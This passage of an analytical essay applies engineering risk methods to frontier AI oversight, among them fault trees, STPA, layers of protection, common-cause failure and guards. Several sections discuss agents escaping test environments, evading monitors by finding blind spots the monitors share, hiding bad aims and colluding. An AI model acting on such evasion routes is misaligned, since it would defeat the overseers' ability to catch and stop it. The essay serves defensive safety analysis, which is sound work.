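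The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody knew how to quantify common-cause failures. They added that nobody can prove such a tree complete. They advised analysts who lacked data to draw the trees anyway and say what they didn't know, "without pressure to quantify" it beyond setting bounds.

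In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later judged that the study's central estimate of reactor risk was about 12 times too high and that Rasmussen's team had been far too confident in it, with error bars about 13 times too narrow.

The core melt at Three Mile Island happened within four years of the study's publication. The study's figure implied roughly a 1 in 100 chance of a core melt in any four years with about 50 reactors running, as there were in 1975. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but this one did vindicate another part of the study. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC wasn't giving these enough attention. Wellock credits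 the study with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident.

The ranking was therefore useful even while the overall estimate was in dispute. An AI developer could use trees in the same way. A fault tree for "an agent gets out of the test environment" would show which failures, such as a forgotten password or an unwatched monitor, appear on the most paths. The developer could fix those first without claiming to know how likely an escape is.

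### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees trace failures, but an accident can happen with every part working as its designer intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

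1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and information coming back up.
3. For every command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.
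4. Work out how each of those unsafe commands could come about.

Carlucci and colleagues applied this to a coding agent inside an imaginary frontier developer, which they based on companies' public documents. One command in their diagram is the order to shut an agent down, which is unsafe if it comes too late. The alert may wait in a queue or approval may take too long, even if the monitor flags the right session, the reviewer understands the alert, and the shutdown itself works. A fault tree for "the shutdown does not work" would miss this delay.

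The delay is plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe reviewing agents' sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive after the company has accepted the agent's code. The company could prevent this by holding the code until the monitor's score is available, though that would slow work somewhat.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. One was to search the published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities. They found that somebody has the authority to widen a model's deployment, but no framework names anybody with the authority to narrow it, though such a person may exist inside a company. The other was to examine how good controls weaken in ordinary use. Staff grant exceptions, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and review more and more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety, so barriers that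 were independent at first weaken together.

Other researchers have tried STPA on different parts of AI. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to a product built on language models, and reports that such models are good at working through the checklist of unsafe commands. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses STPA to examine an AI tool that performs hazard analyses, and derives 29 rules for the tool and the system around it.

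Systematic hazard analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Yet Mylius found no such analysis in the frontier developers' published safety frameworks, which mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts.

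There is still little evidence that STPA works for frontier AI. It has identified plausible hazards, but nobody has published a check of whether those hazards occur or whether removing them prevents accidents. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would draw a different diagram and find different hazards, and they decline to rank the hazards they found. Their study of how controls wear down also assumes that everyone, including the agent, is doing their best, so an agent trying to evade its monitors would need a separate analysis.

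### How much risk to accept

Companies commonly sort hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Likelihood usually changes by a factor of ten at each step, from 1 in 10 a year to 1 in 10,000 and beyond. Severity might run from first aid to death. Each square has a colour, and if a hazard falls in a red square, the company may shut the plant until it has reduced the risk.

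In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published an essay that puts AI on this grid. The author of MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and speaks only for themselves, not for the institute. The essay compares these figures:

| Activity | Figure | What it counts | What kind of number it is |
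|---|---|---|---|
| A well-run refinery | 1 in 10,000 | One death, per year, from a single source | A rough limit from industry practice |
| Crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 | Loss of the crew, per mission | NASA's limit; the actual failure rate is nearer 1 in 100 |
| The first atomic bomb | 3 in 1,000,000 | Igniting the atmosphere, once | The physicist Arthur Compton's personal limit, at second hand |
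| Advanced AI | 5 to 10 in 100 | Human extinction, from the whole field | The median opinion in a 2023 survey of AI experts |

The author concludes that AI is "already well past" the point at which an established industry would halt at once and have its best experts work on the problem until their risk estimates came down. The author roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. The author also complains that no major AI company has published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

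The numbers in the table's last column are less comparable than they look. Refinery engineers can draw on years of records of equipment failures, while the survey figure is a set of opinions about something that has never happened. The refinery figure is also a yearly risk from a single source, whereas the survey figure is a total for an entire field. The author admits most of this, including the lack of historical data, but replies that the exact figure hardly matters, because 5 percent divided by a thousand is still about 17 times Compton's limit.

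But a thousandth of a guess is still a guess, because nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way Compton's colleagues, who understood the physics well enough, could calculate theirs. The argument is stronger on the burden of proof. Mature industries, the author writes, don't begin operations unless they can establish their safety to the required level of confidence, and AI developers can't yet do that. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched will answer that no new technology could pass such a test for every catastrophe people can imagine. A risk matrix can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the hazard is credible.

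The grid also cannot determine how much risk is tolerable. It often treats a thousand accidents with one death each like one accident with a thousand deaths. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought the public minded the single large accident more. Wellock describes how Farmer drew a curve of acceptable risk for reactors in 1967 and made it stricter for the largest releases. The MIRI author compares the refinery limit with the risk of driving, but drivers choose their journeys and benefit from them. People who live near a refinery, or anyone in the world exposed to an AI company's risks, may have neither chosen the risk nor benefited from it.

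Rasmussen's team left the question of acceptability to society at large, whereas AI developers, as Özcan found, mostly answer it for themselves.

### The eight steps and the safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, place hazard analysis within a longer process. They have spent decades on software for systems such as aircraft, and they summarise how engineers build one in eight steps. For an autopilot, these would be:

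1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew and the ways in which the sensors fail.
2. State what the autopilot must do there, such as hold a given altitude.
3. Analyse the hazards, such as the nose dropping without a command.
4. Set safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safeguards themselves create.
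6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the safety case, the argument that all of this makes the autopilot safe enough to fly.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7). Investigators have traced the failures to step 5, and often to earlier steps. So the industry is very good at building to a specification but less good at getting the specification right. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

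General-purpose models make both halves hard. Steps 1 to 5 require knowing the setting in which the system will be used, but the same model may draft letters for one customer and run a computer network for another. Steps 6 and 7 require understanding how the system works, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can trace it in detail. AI developers therefore can't rely on verification as aircraft makers do.

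The first difficulty is smaller for internal deployment. A developer that gives agents to its own staff knows the network, the tasks and the people, so it can carry out steps 1 to 5 for that deployment now. For external uses, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest analysing a set of representative applications.

Their answer to the second difficulty is a guard, a simple program that checks or limits what the complicated one does. Operators can keep a reactor within safe limits by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without measuring everything inside the core. Similarly, a filter can block every connection outside an approved list even if nobody understands what the agent is trying to do. Bloomfield and Rushby found little use of guards in the companies' frameworks, which relied on adjusting the model itself. They criticize this approach for trusting the model to guard against its own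 failures.

Step 8, the safety case, draws on all the other steps. A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each. For a coding agent, the main claim might be that staff can use it on the company's software and it won't act on any outside system. The smaller claims might be that the network has no open route out, that a monitor would catch the agent trying to find one, and that somebody could stop it in time. Britain requires safety cases for offshore platforms. Safety cases are useful mainly because an outsider can see exactly which claim to challenge.

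Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers, since people usually write a safety case for a system they hope to use. They recommend writing doubts into the case as explicit claims, which the developer must then refute or accept as remaining risk. They also distinguish a measurement, such as "the agent never tried to leave during testing", from the more useful claim that "the agent will not try to leave". Getting from the first to the second takes a theory of why behaviour in tests carries over into use, and nobody has a good one yet for models that can recognise a test.

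### First attempts on frontier models

The most detailed published risk estimates are for cyberattacks by criminals and spies who use AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They then estimated how AI changes each factor and ran many random simulations to get a range for the yearly damage.

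In seven of the nine, the AI models of the time raised the total risk. The uncertainty was large, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack. Language models simulating experts supplied the rest, and a human expert checked for implausible values. Where the two could be compared, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more certain of their estimates. Their greater certainty is a concern because overconfidence was the main fault that Lewis and colleagues found in the 1975 study.

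Carlucci and colleagues think this kind of calculation fails at every stage when applied to loss of control over an AI system. There is no established way to divide the path to disaster into steps, no such disaster has occurred from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply the inputs. Smaller escapes, like the break-in at Hugging Face, could provide frequencies for the lower branches of a tree, but not for the top.

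Work on safety cases has so far produced only sketches. Korbak and colleagues published one in 2025 for an agent doing research inside an AI company. Mylius applied STPA to the same scenario and concluded that the method can find causes of harm that a less structured search may miss. A developer could use STPA to check a safety case for gaps. Mylius also cites Greenblatt, another researcher, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because strong security and protection against a scheming model are both so difficult.

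Companies have begun to publish risk reports on their own models. Anthropic issued a pilot report on sabotage in 2025 and reports on two newer models in February and April 2026. Even with such public material, Carlucci and colleagues could not find the incident frequencies and review workloads needed for a numerical estimate, data that only the developers have. They propose that developers publish summary figures and show the full records to an auditor in confidence, because the details could also help an attacker.

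## Redundancy and layers of protection

Once a team has found a hazard, it has to decide how many barriers to use and how far to trust them as a set. Teams usually estimate the chance that every barrier fails by multiplying the individual chances of failure, which quickly gives very small numbers. This is correct only if the barriers fail independently, and barriers within the same plant or company often don't.

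### Surviving any single failure

Nuclear designers begin with the single-failure criterion, a rule that American regulators introduced in the 1960s. It requires a safety system to work even if any one of its parts has failed. If cooling the core in an emergency takes one pump, the plant needs at least two, each with its own power supply, because the failure of a shared supply would stop both. An inspector can check that a design meets the rule by going through the drawings part by part, without estimating how often pumps fail.

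The rule deals with random failures, such as a bearing that wears out early. Two identical pumps satisfy it even if both have the same bearing defect. The Atomic Energy Commission recognized this gap in its 1971 design criteria, which listed simultaneous, non-random failures of redundant parts among the matters still unsettled (quoted in NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, 2024).

Designers have two main remedies. One is diversity, which means using redundant parts that work on different principles. American reactors, for example, must have two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction. One uses control rods. The other often adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water, so a jammed rod doesn't affect it. The second remedy is physical separation, which puts distance or a solid wall between redundant parts so that one fire can't reach them all.

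A design may need both, as several accidents in Downer (2009), *When Failure is an Option*, illustrate. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. An identical backup took over, came to the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later. Moving the backup to the far end of the rocket would have made no difference. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Those systems had differently designed power sources, but their pipes ran through the same part of the fuselage. And in 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines were well apart on the wings, but they took in the same air. (They restarted once the aircraft had dropped out of the cloud.)

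### Counting the layers

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, turns a set of barriers into a number. Engineers at several chemical companies worked it out in the 1990s, and their textbook appeared in 2001. They take one accident scenario at a time and calculate:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × each layer's probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a layer fails when it is needed. Suppose the level gauge at the petrol depot sticks during filling once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A separate alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10. The automatic switch also fails 1 time in 10, and the wall around the tank fails to hold the petrol 1 time in 100. Petrol gets past the wall 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. If the owner's limit is once in a million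 years, the depot needs another layer that works at least nine times in ten.

These figures are accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, remark that nobody needs software to add up the zeros. Bridges and Dowell, the 2001 textbook's main authors, are more worried about what people put into the calculation.

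A barrier has to pass several tests before an analyst may count it. AIChE's *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, asks for layers that are effective, independent and auditable. With the detail that Bridges and colleagues add, the tests come to this:

- The layer must prevent the particular accident under study by itself, and in time.
- It must not depend on the equipment or people whose failure started the trouble, or on those in any other layer.
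- Its failure figure must cover everything that could stop it from working, including human error.
- The site must maintain and test it, and the site's own records must support the figure.

The wall at the depot passes the test of effectiveness for a spreading pool of petrol, but not for an explosion. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England. The wall caught the liquid, but the vapour exploded. The fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days, and the accident cost about £1 billion. It injured 43 people and killed nobody, but it happened early on a Sunday, when few people were at work. Bridges and colleagues think that most analysts would have predicted only a fire inside the wall. If the wall is not counted, the calculation for the depot gives an overflow with a dangerous vapour cloud once in 1,000 years, a hundred times the frequency in the first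 calculation.

Relief valves, which open to let out excess pressure, show why the failure figure must cover the whole layer. Studies at several companies found that the valve itself has a 0.1 to 2 percent chance of failing. But crews also fit hand-operated valves on either side to isolate it for servicing, and the studies found these closed by mistake 1 to 4 percent of the time, even when they were tagged as sealed open. A committee of the industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety therefore told sites to assume that the whole arrangement fails 1 time in 10 until they could prove otherwise.

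Independence is the most important test. An analyst may not count the same work crew twice in one scenario, even if different members would respond. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies count one shutdown system with two sensors and two valves as two systems to get a better number, although a single controller ran both. When layers share parts, the analyst must use a fault tree or an event tree instead of multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

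An AI developer that followed these rules would have fewer layers than it might like. Because a monitor counts only together with the engineer who responds to it, a second monitor that alerts the same engineer does not add a layer. The developer would also need to know how often the engineer responds correctly and in time, which it can learn only from drills. (Most chemical companies, according to Bridges and colleagues, don't test their operators' responses to critical alarms either.)

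### When layers fail together

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two channels fails with probability q, then:

chance that both fail = ((1 − beta) × q)² + beta × q

If two independent channels each fail 1 time in 100, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each channel's failures are shared with the other, the chance that both fail is 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925, which is more than ten times as high.

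| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 5,050 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 percent | about 1 in 199 | about 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third channel barely improves reliability, because the shared failures disable that channel too. Reducing the shared fraction, called beta, from 10 percent to 1 percent makes the original pair more than five times less likely to fail. A designer with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on making the channels different. The model is crude, and it requires an estimate of beta. Engineers can base that estimate on decades of failure data for valves and relays, but they are mostly guessing for a new kind of system.

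In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant were using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame lit the foam sealant. The fire lasted about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled all the emergency cooling systems at one of the plant's two running reactors. Each system had its own pumps, but the systems' cables ran close together. Operators kept the reactor's core covered with water by using pumps meant for other jobs. In 1980 the NRC issued rules for keeping a plant's redundant shutdown cables apart. For instance, a plant may separate them with a barrier that resists fire for three hours, or leave 20 feet between them free of anything that burns and add fire detectors and automatic extinguishing.

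Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. The operator had planned for about 6 metres. Most of the generators stood in basements and relied on seawater for cooling. Three were air-cooled and stood higher up, so the plant had some diversity and some separation. But the water reached the electrical switchgear that two of those three needed to supply power. The only generator that kept working served reactors 5 and 6, which did not melt down, while three of the other four reactors did.

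US regulations in the eCFR define a backup supply for such blackouts as one with "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the plant's other supplies. Designers who understand this principle can still miss a specific hazard, such as a flood, because they have to identify everything that two supplies have in common, including the height of the switchgear.

People can also be a shared cause of failure. Downer describes a three-engined Lockheed airliner on which the same maintenance staff checked all three engines and left the oil seals out of each one. Managers at Bhopal had neglected the plant's four protections in much the same way.

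### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software doesn't wear out, so it rarely has the random failures that the single-failure criterion covers. A program fails because it contains a mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake. The NRC's guidance therefore treats identical software in redundant systems as a weakness. It also states that all but fairly simple digital systems are too complex to test fully.

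An obvious remedy is to have several teams write the program separately and take a vote among the programs' outputs, which engineers call N-version programming. If the versions fail independently, a vote among three of them should almost never be wrong. Nancy Leveson, who later developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, and John Knight tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 random tests that differed for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

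Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together. The students had found the same things difficult. For instance, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. The students hadn't copied from one another, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities.

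Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average version failed about 700 times in a million, while a vote among three versions picked at random would have failed at most about 37 times, roughly a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so multiplying their failure probabilities in the usual way would have underestimated the system's failure rate more than thirtyfold.

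Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in the original paper that their experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not conclude that the technique never works. But one good counterexample is enough to show that separate teams do not guarantee independent failures. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that separately written versions are independent at the very low failure rates aircraft need, because the tests would take too long.

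The question has come up again because AI has made programs so cheap to write that expense no longer holds the technique back. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with having language models write many versions from one specification. But versions written by the same model have more in common than those written by the 27 students.

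### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Frontier developers already describe their safety work as defence in depth. Much of this work consists of alignment techniques, which are ways of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked to what extent these techniques would fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, and the last nine add no protection. The actual probability is presumably somewhere in between, but that range spans a factor of a billion, so we can infer very little about the risk from the number of layers alone.

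They then took seven techniques:

- training on human ratings of a model's answers
- training on another AI's ratings
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
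- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and a stronger AI learns from the result

For each one, they considered whether seven conditions could make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail (of seven) |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | 6 |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | 4, and 1 unclear |
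| Models start hiding bad aims early in training | 4 |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas | 4 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3, and 1 unclear |
| The technique costs more than developers will pay | 2, and 1 unclear |

Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already build models. But they share nearly all their weaknesses, so using all three gives a developer much less protection than three methods with independent weaknesses would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with the other methods but cost more. Dung and Mai see the most promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because in their table the only weakness the two share is bad generalisation.

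Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they judged each box in the table by argument, without measuring anything. Some boxes are debatable even by their own account, since they mark iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion but suggest in the text that it is prone to both. A shared weakness also doesn't establish that failures are correlated, because two techniques that both suffer from bad generalisation might fail in different situations. A condition that would defeat many techniques does no harm if it never arises. The study also leaves out monitoring and testing, which are closer to the barriers of a chemical plant. It is most useful as a list of shared causes of failure to check for, much as a fire engineer would check which cables share a room.

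### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often different language models fail on the same tasks, though mostly on exam-style questions. Shared failures matter for safety because developers use models to check other models. If an agent and its monitor have the same blind spot, the monitor is least useful where the agent is most likely to go wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using one public set of results covering 349 models and another covering 71. The overlap was substantial. Two versions of Meta's Llama agreed on 97 percent of their joint errors, which is unsurprising, but a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of theirs, with no publicly stated connection between them. Buying a monitor from a different company therefore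 does not guarantee diversity. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so a developer that chooses the best model for every layer may lose some independence between layers.

Majority voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Weak models probably account for part of that gap, but 15 reasonably good models with independent errors would have done much better.

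*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same thing between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All four models got the same 6 of 46 hard science questions wrong, and they tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small and some of the results were not statistically significant, so this is only mild support. The paper also suggests that some of the questions may have been faulty, which could explain shared errors without similar training.

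None of these studies measured how often two monitors miss the same dangerous action by an agent, which a safety calculation would need. An agent trying to evade its monitors would look for actions they all miss, so average agreement on exam questions probably understates how often the monitors would fail together.

A weaker safeguard that fails independently can add more protection than a stronger one that shares failures with existing safeguards. Suppose a monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the developer adds a second, equally reliable monitor that shares half its failures with the first, the beta-factor formula gives a combined miss rate of about 1 in 199. If the developer instead adds a crude check that misses 1 in 10 but is fully independent, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000, about a fifth as high. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often prioritize a technique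 with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

### Guards that work on a different principle

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple programs that limit a complicated one. These are good candidates for that crude check. A guard might restrict an agent to approved addresses, cap its spending or make certain files read-only.

Such a guard fails for different reasons than a model does. Somebody may mistype an address or leave out a server, but the guard has no training that could generalize badly to a new situation, and no aims to hide. It can also be small enough for an engineer to check completely. The NRC warns that digital systems are too complex to test fully, but it makes an exception for simple designs. A monitor built from a language model is far too complex to check completely.

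The nuclear rules limit the links between a reactor's protection system and its ordinary controls, so that problems in the controls can't easily disable the protection. The equivalent for AI is that no account the agent can use should be able to change the guard. The NRC also expects a control room to have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. An AI developer could likewise give its staff a way to stop all agents that doesn't run on the machines where the agents work.

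A guard can enforce only what somebody can state as a simple rule. It can block a connection to an unapproved address, but it can't detect harmful code that an agent sends to an approved one. That still takes a person or another model, so guards supplement monitors but don't replace them. Guards are also not fully independent of other software barriers. An agent that is very good at finding software flaws makes every such barrier more likely to fail, so its skill acts as a common cause of failure. And if the developer has the same model write the guard and the agent's tools, both may contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes even in programs written by students who had never spoken to each other.

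Diversity also costs money, because staff have to understand and maintain two kinds of equipment. Under a policy change the NRC's commissioners made in 2023, an applicant doesn't have to install a different kind of backup for a digital system if it can show that a common-cause failure there would add little risk. That is reasonable for a reactor, because engineers have a detailed risk model to support their case. AI developers don't have one yet, which is a reason for them to keep a different kind of backup.

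### When more protection means less safety

Redundancy can also make a system more dangerous. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts were urging nuclear sites to hire more guards, and Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways.

An added component makes a system more complicated and can itself cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the attackers.

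People also shirk when they know others are checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews.

Finally, people who feel safer take more risks. Norman gives the example of operators who run a machine past its first limit because they know there is a second. He also warns that the most dedicated workers will disable whatever gets in the way of the job, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket.

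All of this could happen at an AI company. An engineer who knows that two AI reviewers have already passed a change may only skim it. A team may give agents wider access because a new monitor is watching them, leaving the risk the same or higher. Staff under a deadline may switch off a safeguard that keeps blocking legitimate work. These are guesses, but they are plausible for a company under the time pressure that Robinson described.

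How worrying the argument is depends on the size of the effects, about which Sagan had little evidence. In his model of shirking, one guard stops an attack 75 percent of the time, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection then peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) changes one assumption, so that each extra guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of what remains. Protection then climbs to about 92 percent with five guards and declines only slowly. With a reduction of 5 percent, it rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any force of ordinary size.

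Bunn also pointed out that having more guards can make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and a site needs enough staff before it can require two people to be present for every critical task. He wanted sites to use data from mock attacks to determine whether adding guards helps. An AI developer could run a similar test more easily by planting known faults in code and comparing how many its reviewers catch when they think they are alone and when they think others have already checked. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how strong it is at a real site.

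Adding redundant parts can make a system less safe. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on 1 flight in 10, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing both is 1 percent and the chance of an explosion is about 2 percent. With four, the chance of losing them all is almost zero, but the chance of an explosion rises to nearly 4 percent, so the four-engine aircraft is more dangerous. An extra AI monitor poses the same problem if it needs broad access to a company's systems, because an attacker who takes over the monitor gets that access too.

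Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking, and they argue that it is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers do better to remove the hazard or simplify the design so that fewer parts can interact. A chemical company that replaces a toxic ingredient with a harmless one doesn't need a scrubber. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is to remove the AI's access to any password, network connection or payment account that a task doesn't need.

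## Testing before and during operation

Chemical plants test their equipment partly to get the failure data needed for a layer of protection analysis. Tests can also reveal mistakes in the engineers' understanding, but only if the engineers write down beforehand what they expect to measure. Suppose they predict that a pump will deliver 100 litres a second, the plant needs at least 80, and the pump delivers 140. The pump passes the test, but its output is 40 percent higher than predicted. Until the engineers know why, they have less reason to trust their other predictions, including those about accidents too dangerous to stage.

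### Chicago Pile-1

In late 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. It was a stack of graphite blocks, many with lumps of uranium inside. It had no cooling system or radiation shield and stood in the middle of a large city, so the team could not just switch it on to see what happened.

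When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below k = 1 every chain of splitting nuclei dies out. At 1 the reaction keeps itself going, and the reactor is "critical". Above 1 it grows. Uranium emits a few neutrons unprompted, and in a pile below critical each of them leads on average to this many neutrons in all:

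1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

That is 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The count rises steeply near the critical size, which makes it hard to extrapolate. Its reciprocal falls smoothly to zero, so the builders could draw a line through their measurements and extend it to see where it would reach zero.

They did this as the pile grew, using a similar quantity adjusted for the pile's size, and forecast from the line that it would reach critical size at the 57th layer. They finished that layer on the night of 1 December, with neutron-absorbing cadmium rods in place, and the measurement agreed with the forecast.

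The next day a physicist named George Weil drew out the last rod in steps, mostly of a foot or less. Before each step Fermi calculated on a slide rule where the neutron count would level off, and afterwards he checked the reading against his figure. *The First Pile*, an official account from the 1940s by Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell, describes the test. Late in the morning a safety rod dropped in automatically because somebody had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In mid-afternoon he announced that the count would keep climbing after the next step. It did, and the pile reached about half a watt before he had the rods put back.

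Fermi backed up his calculations with people ready to shut the pile down. One man stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and three others waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. But the calculations would have given the earliest warning. Checking only whether the pile was under control would have revealed no problem until the last step, whereas a neutron count that levelled off at a different value than he had predicted would have shown Fermi that his value of k was wrong while he still had some margin.

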